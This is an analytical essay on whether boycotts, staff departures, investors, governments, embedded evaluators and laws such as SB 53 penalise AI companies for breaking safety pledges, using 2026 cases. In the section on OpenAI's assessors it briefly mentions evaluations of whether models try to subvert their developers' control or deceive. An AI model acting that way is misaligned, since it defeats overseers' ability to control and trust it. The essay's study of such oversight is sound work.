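Three months later, the boycott appeared to have worked. According to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026), ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May, its lowest yet. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%.

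The boycott can explain only a little of that fall. QuitGPT, the campaign behind it, claimed that 4 million people had joined. ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users in June, so if all 4 million had left for good, its share would have dropped by about 0.2 percentage points, but it dropped by at least 3.6. The campaign's count leaves out people who left without signing up and people who never started using ChatGPT because of the deal, but it also includes people who signed up and kept using the app.

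ChatGPT's share fell mainly because its rivals grew faster. Its monthly users rose by 62% in a year, while Claude's rose by 640%. Pearl notes that in those months OpenAI also began showing adverts in ChatGPT, shifted its strategy towards business customers and closed its video app, Sora. Claude was already climbing too. It ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic mocked ChatGPT's adverts in its Super Bowl commercials, and had been in the top ten since.

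By late September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, compared with the 800 million Altman announced for ChatGPT a year earlier. The two counts may not cover quite the same products, but any loss from the boycott is too small to see in them. As with Tesla, though, growth can hide a loss, and estimating it would require a comparison group like the one in the Tesla study. Sensor Tower's detailed figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they can't be used to estimate a half-life.

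### Anthropic's pledge in the same week

TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of technology news, reported on 25 February that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge. Three days later, Claude reached the top of the App Store. Anthropic gained users at a record rate that week, even though it was the obvious target for any customers who wanted to punish a company for breaking a safety pledge.

Most of the new users may never have heard of the pause pledge, even though it was probably the best known in the industry. If so, *p* in the deterrence condition would be close to zero for them. Some may have heard of it but cared more about the Pentagon contract, which Anthropic had just given up rather than break its own limits. They had a decent reason to, because in reputation models buyers learn most from conduct that an opportunist would avoid, and an opportunist would probably have signed the contract.

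The episode is therefore some evidence that customers reward a company for keeping its word when the stand is public and easy to understand. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react if a company quietly skipped a test. Ordinary users can also imagine being harmed by surveillance themselves, whereas a pause pledge protects against a catastrophe that may never come.

In June 2026, Anthropic had to change safeguards that directly affected its customers. The safeguards altered how a model handled some requests without telling the user. After complaints, including from people who usually defend the company, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible within 48 hours, according to The Daily AI Digest. It kept the safeguards, but making them visible also made them easier to get round.

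### Staff

Employees have punished their companies more directly. Jan Leike, a senior researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its treatment of the Superalignment team and joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to stop using agreements that prevented staff from criticising them over risks.

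Such agreements reduce *p*, because staff see far more than outsiders do. OpenAI had just released its former employees from clauses of this kind, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose their shares. Anthropic had similar clauses in some severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If that is right, the scandal at OpenAI led Anthropic to let more of its former staff say what they saw, which is probably the most useful correction in the record.

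Data on hiring are scarce. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

This is what a penalty on OpenAI would look like, but other explanations fit as well. Anthropic was smaller and growing quickly, so a new employee could expect more responsibility and perhaps a bigger gain on shares. Google DeepMind's retention was nearly as good as Anthropic's, although DeepMind published its framework later and Google was late with a safety report. The figures also predate February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. If engineers had preferred Anthropic because of the pledge, the flow from OpenAI should have slowed after that, and repeating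 the count would show whether it did.

On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk over the following days, which grew when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined only that year, attracted by Anthropic's reputation for safety. He still thought the safety work there was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

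A reputation for safety attracts employees, and some of them will be the first to leave when they stop believing in it. But Coxon's is only one departure, and Coxon objected to the AI race as a whole, not to a particular broken pledge.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November changed what its staff have at stake. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’: Anthropic IPO*). An employee who still holds the other 90% loses money if a public dispute lowers the share price. An employee who has become rich can afford to leave on principle, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they did so or simply retired early.

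### Investors

Investors put a much higher value on Anthropic after it dropped its pledge than before.

| Date | What Anthropic had just done | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell short | $4 billion |
| February 2026 | Raised $30 billion; dropped the promise the same month | $380 billion |
| June 2026 | Was preparing to list its shares | $965 billion |
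| 19 November 2026 | Listed its shares | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.75 trillion at the close |

The 2023 figure comes from Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the February figure from Attack of the Fanboy, and the June figure from *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the value at the listing's offer price. The closing value follows from the 17% rise that day.

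Business growth explains most of this. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI's valuation also rose, from $300 billion in March 2025, just before it loosened its framework, to $500 billion that October.

Anthropic's rising valuation shows that the penalty was small compared with whatever else investors were paying for, but not that it was zero. If the rewrite had cost the company 2% of its value in February, the loss would have been about $7.6 billion, too small to detect in a gain of nearly $600 billion over the next four months. Dropping the pledge may even have raised the valuation, since a company that has promised to stop under some conditions is a riskier investment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company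 had given in to the market.

The first day of trading is limited evidence of how investors reacted to the criticism. On 18 November, critics published a statement calling the company unsafe. Its shares began trading the next day and closed 17% above the offer price, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows. A first-day gain depends heavily on how low the company and its banks set the offer price, and these shares had no earlier market price from which to calculate an abnormal return.

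Investors do see a loss of trust as a risk for Anthropic. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes called AI accidents a real investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and less trust from business customers, and he noted that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the company's prospectus would list public hostility to AI as a key risk. An accident would therefore probably hurt the share price, but changing a policy document without an accident has not visibly done so. This gives a company a useful incentive to avoid disasters that the public would trace back to it, though it would have that incentive without making any pledges.

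### Governments

Legislators have responded to broken pledges mostly by writing letters. Five US senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 about the computing power it had promised the Superalignment team, and OpenAI replied by reinterpreting the promise. A Senate subcommittee heard from former OpenAI insiders that September. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, according to TIME. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. By then the model had been public for five months and the report was already out.

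These letters forced the companies to state a position, which helps anyone checking the next pledge. Neither company appears to have lost a contract or influence over policy because of them. More recently, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but her complaint was that the listing could bring risk into the financial system.

The harshest penalty that a government has imposed on an AI company over its principles was for keeping them. Because Anthropic kept to its limits on military use, it lost its federal business and was given a label that the US usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The contract was worth little more than 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, but the label could have frightened off other customers. Companies that watched this would learn that keeping a promise can also be expensive, at least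 if their government dislikes the promise.

Losing its best model for a few weeks would cost an AI company more than any boycott has so far, and governments can impose that loss. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic could not restore it to users worldwide until 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither decision seems to have been a response to a broken pledge, but a government that used this power to enforce pledges would give companies a much stronger financial reason to keep them.

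Some companies hope that a good record will win them influence over the law. Anthropic still had enough standing to be drafting legislation in October 2026, eight months after the rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But Anthropic risked having its bill disliked, which is a milder problem than being ignored.

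### The November statement

Anthropic's most lasting penalty has come from people who were once its natural allies. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of trading on its reputation for safety despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

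The signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and some people who want AI companies to go faster. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and there were more than 1,000 by 24 November.

*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, made three charges against Anthropic: that it dropped its pause commitments in February, that it sold investors on the same self-improvement it warned about, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. So a few critics who remembered the broken pledge could still use it against Anthropic nearly nine months later, when the company had the most to lose from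 bad publicity.

"Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced in a blog post and the press covered within a day. It fits some of the smaller changes better. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI in 2024, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI. Readers who know about these ties may discount the charges, though the ties don't make the charges wrong.

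OpenAI has weakened its pledges too, but no comparable coalition has called OpenAI unsafe in these terms. The reason, according to the statement's introduction, is that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Surdu-Nardella and her colleagues similarly found that companies with good reputations are seen as hypocrites and lose standing once people are sure they did wrong. A company that never claims to be careful will attract less of this kind of criticism, so a heavy penalty for hypocrisy may lead companies to promise less.

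Anthropic had answered a similar attack in September from Coxon, who accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its scaling policy, whose main promise it had dropped in February. The comparison with the industry may well be true, since outside graders have ranked Anthropic first, but it doesn't show that the company kept its promise.

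It is hard to say how much losing these allies will hurt Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company fell out with the safety movement that helped to create it while growing into a public company. The movement supplied some of its early staff and much of its credibility. Losing that support would badly hurt a new company, but Anthropic has just raised $81 billion and can probably find engineers elsewhere. Mowshowitz, a regular critic, still credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, so the break is not complete.

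### Surveys of public trust

Surveys that repeat the same question should detect a slow loss of trust that doesn't show up in sales or share prices. In Edelman's yearly *Trust Barometer*, the share of Americans who trusted AI companies fell from 50% in 2019 to 35% in 2024. Most of that period was before the White House commitments of July 2023, so broken pledges can't have caused most of the fall. Gallup and Bentley University asked a different question and found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. During that time, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, and Google and xAI missed their deadlines.

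Neither survey covers individual companies, so neither can be used to measure a penalty that moves people from one AI company to another. Both show that most Americans already distrusted the industry, which leaves each company with less trust to lose. Somebody who assumes that all AI companies break their promises learns nothing new when one of them does. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, reacted this way when Anthropic ended its pause pledge, saying that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

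### How far a few cases can be trusted

None of the eight lapses appears to have driven away a noticeable number of customers, but the sample is small. If a broken pledge had a 30% chance of causing such a loss, the chance of seeing none in eight would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If it had a 20% chance, the figure would be 17%. So the record makes it unlikely that customers usually punish broken pledges, but it can't rule out that they do so one time in five. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, which they aren't, since the same few companies and the same small group of critics appear in most of them.

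There is also no comparison group for measuring lost growth, because every leading AI company has weakened or missed a pledge. Sales in this market multiply within a year, so even a severe penalty could look like slightly slower growth.

The best argument that reputational penalties deter companies is that we see only the promises companies chose to break. A company that expects a ruinous reaction will keep its word, so the broken pledges will tend to be the ones that companies correctly expected to do them little harm. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms could be an example of a company keeping its word for this reason. Amodei said the company could not accept the terms "in good conscience", but he also had staff who would have objected and customers who turned out to care. On this view, the boycott of ChatGPT showed companies how much a visible betrayal can hurt them, and it led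 OpenAI to change a government contract within days. The gag clauses, the hidden safeguards and Leike's move to a rival also fit this view.

Almost any record would fit this argument. If companies broke many pledges without suffering, its supporters can say that breaking them carried little penalty, and if companies broke none, they can say the threat worked. The argument is more persuasive if a company has kept an expensive safety pledge that it would otherwise have dropped. The best candidate is OpenAI's slower release of Astra in August 2026, but the Hugging Face incident may explain that just as well.

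The opposing argument is that the companies corrected only what was easy to correct. OpenAI reworded a contract, Anthropic made a filter visible, and Google and xAI released overdue documents. The expensive promises stayed broken, even though staff resigned over the Superalignment team and more than a thousand people signed a statement about Anthropic's weakened pledges. Companies also made corrections fastest when customers were upset about something that affected them. Most safety pledges protect other people, and critics who remember those broken pledges for years have had little they could withhold from the companies.

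## Records, auditors and laws that make a penalty last

These weaknesses have partial remedies. A record can preserve what an audience forgets, an evaluator can inspect what outsiders can't see, and a court can impose a penalty even if nobody is still angry. Each remedy affects different terms of the deterrence condition: the chance *p* that somebody notices a broken pledge, the size of the loss *L*, its half-life *h*, or the gain *G* from breaking the pledge.

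### What happens when a record disappears

American credit files offer an unusually clean test of how far a penalty depends on the record. Federal law makes credit bureaus remove a personal bankruptcy from a borrower's file after ten years, and the removal changes nothing else about the borrower.

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed the credit reports of about 44,000 past bankrupts and 20,000 other consumers between 1994 and 1997. Just before the bankruptcy was deleted from their reports, the most creditworthy bankrupts had higher credit scores than 40% to 50% of the other consumers. In the year of the deletion, they overtook another 19% of the other consumers. Card companies gave high-scoring bankrupts about $1,800 more credit than the usual trend predicted. In a smaller monthly sample, new cards began to appear about six months after the deletion.

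Lenders had therefore held the bankruptcy against these people for nine years or more, and stopped almost as soon as they could no longer see it. A penalty like this has no natural half-life because whoever keeps the record decides how long it lasts, so record-keeping mainly affects *h*.

The law binds only the credit bureaus. A lender with its own record of a 12-year-old default could apparently still refuse a loan because of it, but card companies seem to have relied on the bureaus. Deleting the record made almost no difference to bankrupt people with very low credit scores, whose files contained other reasons for lenders to refuse them. By analogy, a record of a broken pledge should hurt a company with a good reputation more than one that people already distrust.

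Some lenders still accept borrowers with a visible record of bankruptcy. Musto cites an earlier finding that 16% of recent bankrupts had a new lender within a year and 53% within five years. Lenders as a group want borrowers to fear bankruptcy, but each may think a particular bankrupt is a good customer. The exclusion of defaulters breaks down for the same reason in Bhaskar and Thomas's model.

Records can also lead people who lost nothing to impose a penalty. The economists Bos and Liberman studied a policy change in Sweden that removed some people's past defaults from public view earlier than others'. Those whose records disappeared earlier were more likely to have a job and earned more. An employer doesn't lose money when an applicant defaults on a loan, so here a record increased *L* by extending the penalty beyond the lenders. Employers may have seen a default as a sign of character,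 although customers of British financial firms apparently did not see misconduct that hurt outsiders that way.

### Who keeps the record on AI companies

The sources for a record of AI pledges are fairly good. Anthropic publishes a change log, web archives hold old versions of many companies' frameworks, and the Midas Project watches for edits. METR maintains a comparison of what the companies' policies have in common, which it updated in December 2025.

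But nobody has to look at any of this. A lender checks a credit file before each loan because it could otherwise lose money. Climate targets had a public record too, and newspapers mostly ignored it. A tracker of AI pledges raises *p* among people who already follow the subject and helps critics revive an old story, but it will not change *h* much unless somebody consults it when making a decision.

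A record of broken pledges is most likely to affect decisions when a firm's purchasing department renews a contract, an insurer sets a premium, or a government chooses a supplier. Adding a few questions about past pledges to a purchasing form would probably help more than a better archive. Entries would have to be as clear as those in a credit file, which is easy for a missed publication date but hard for a disputed threshold. They need not be permanent, since in some of Pei's models a very long record makes a single lapse look like an exception.

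### Evaluators inside the companies

Trackers can record only what companies publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go beyond publishing by giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

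Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

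METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

That right makes the arrangement better than the erasable records in game theory, where buyers can't tell that anything is missing. Readers of METR's report know that something was left out and roughly what it was, but they still have to trust METR about the rest.

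A committee of British MPs tried to get around this by asking Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, at least if the committee can keep the material confidential, because Anthropic's stated worry is that it could help other developers.

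In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An outsider with only the published text would have found it much harder to make that criticism.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to do this job. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away METR's access whenever it likes, looks more serious. METR's criticisms in May and its open account of the redactions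 in November suggest that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle in borderline cases.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations that would work inside it.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
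| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls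 this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the programme falls well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

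Restrictions on assessors talking to staff are a serious weakness, because staff are the most likely to know if the company skipped a test. An assessor who has to ask the company first learns less, and employees may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026 and did not mention Altman's promise. This resembles how OpenAI redescribed its Superalignment pledge. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described. Critics caught the discrepancy at once because Altman had made the promise publicly only two months earlier.

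Evaluators mainly affect *p*, which is the product of several probabilities. For example, using invented numbers, if an evaluator would discover a broken pledge 80% of the time, could publish enough to prove it in half of those cases, and would get wide coverage for half of those reports, the overall probability is 20%. Removing redactions from the reports would double it to 40%, while perfect detection with the redactions still in place would raise it only to 25%.

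Delaying a report weakens the penalty less than redacting it. A three-month delay reduces the penalty's present value by about 2.5% at a 10% discount rate and by about 10% at a 40% rate. But if the company releases the model during those three months, nobody can use the report to object before the release.

There is some reason to expect more from these evaluators than from the chemical industry's inspectors, because METR and Apollo examine what the models do, whereas the inspectors checked procedures. Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work, although he cites a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI.

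### A promise to hire auditors

All of this still depends on the companies' consent. No law required Anthropic to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, and in September it declined to do so, according to Ruberry's (2026) Semafor article, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

Signatories of the White House accord voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

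The accord is itself a pledge, so it adds no legal penalty. The dates do raise *p*, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But they don't determine how much the auditor can see, so a company could keep its word by signing a narrow contract before the deadline.

### What the laws punish

Laws act more directly, because they can make a company's own framework enforceable in court. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that act as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. It has been in force since January 2026.

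| Law | What it asks for | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks; a code of practice says how | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

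SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the company must keep it current. A California Legislature analysis lists failing to comply with one's own framework among the offences, which comes close to making a safety pledge enforceable. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a few weeks after the law took effect, so California's attorney general could in principle have asked a judge whether the company's wording was as ambiguous as OpenAI said.

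The $1 million fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or $1 million roughly every quarter of an hour. If the law deters anyone, it will mostly do so through *p* and *h*. Staff can report problems with some legal protection, companies must report serious incidents, and a court ruling would settle whether a company broke its word. Guilty verdicts hurt companies' ratings when reports of misconduct alone did not, so a $1 million judgment could cost a company far more than $1 million.

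Legislators weakened some of these features before the bill passed. A California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing anything. The last two probably matter more than the smaller fine because they make a broken pledge harder to notice.

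An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size and, as in California, limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will write and enforce the rules. A specialist regulator with a continuing job is less likely than the public to lose interest, which should help with both *p* and *h*.

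The European fine is large enough to affect *L* by itself. At Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, its maximum fine would approach $1 billion. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Under the code's safety chapter, they are expected to write a framework with measurable levels of risk and follow it. The framework goes to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see at most a summary. The regulator's power to demand information therefore takes the place of public attention. The fine is for breaking the act, though, so a company that broke a more demanding promise it had made elsewhere would not necessarily owe anything.

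In 2026 several state attorneys general used older laws to sue OpenAI over its claims about the safety of ChatGPT. State consumer laws forbid deceptive statements by sellers, so a safety claim can become evidence in court even if no AI law mentions it. These laws suit promises that affect the customer's own use of the product, like Volkswagen's claims about its diesel cars. They would be harder to use against a company that abandoned a promise to pause training, since few customers subscribed because of that promise.

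A law can also reduce *G*. A company that keeps a costly pledge while its rivals ignore it pays for the safeguard and loses customers. If the law requires every rival to adopt the same safeguard, the company has no lost customers to win back by breaking its pledge. This works only if the law catches cheats, since a company that cheats while all its rivals comply gains a bigger lead than it would without the law.

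### Whether companies will promise less

If it is illegal for a company to break its own safety framework, its lawyers will want the framework to be vague, because each specific commitment is another one the company could violate. American consumer law also encourages vagueness, because courts tend to treat claims such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that deceives nobody.

Some companies have behaved as this objection predicts. Meta refused to sign the European code, citing legal uncertainty. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Departing from that policy may therefore not break the law. More companies dropped their climate targets in countries that require environmental disclosure, although the data could not show why.

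Companies were vague long before they faced fines. The discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised was written before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025, before the bill passed. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge weeks after the law came into force, but it cited competition. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. California's exemption for statements made in good faith also protects a company that describes its safety work honestly and turns out to be wrong, so candour is less risky than the objection implies.

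A large penalty would discourage some pledges, which might even be useful. Suppose a pledge brings a company $50 million of goodwill, and breaking it would cost $1 billion. A careless company that sees a 10% chance of breaking it expects to lose $100 million, so it doesn't make the pledge. A careful one that sees a 2% chance expects to lose $20 million, so it does. If the penalty were only $100 million, both would make the pledge, and nobody could use it to tell them apart. Responsible Care had this problem, because careless chemical companies could join as easily as careful ones.

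The people a pledge is meant to protect gain little from knowing which company is careless if that company doesn't change its behavior. This is the best argument for a legal minimum, which also applies to companies that promise nothing. Meta has to comply with the AI Act even though it didn't sign the code, and a large developer in California can't avoid SB 53 by declining to write a framework.

These laws don't specify how strict the framework must be. In California, a company chooses its own danger thresholds, so it can comply by setting undemanding ones and following them. A minimum requirement stops companies from staying silent, but they can still be vague unless legislators or regulators also specify the content. The European code partly does this by asking for measurable levels.

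Regulators would also need someone to check whether a company had stayed within the limits. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore still there because the companies invited them.
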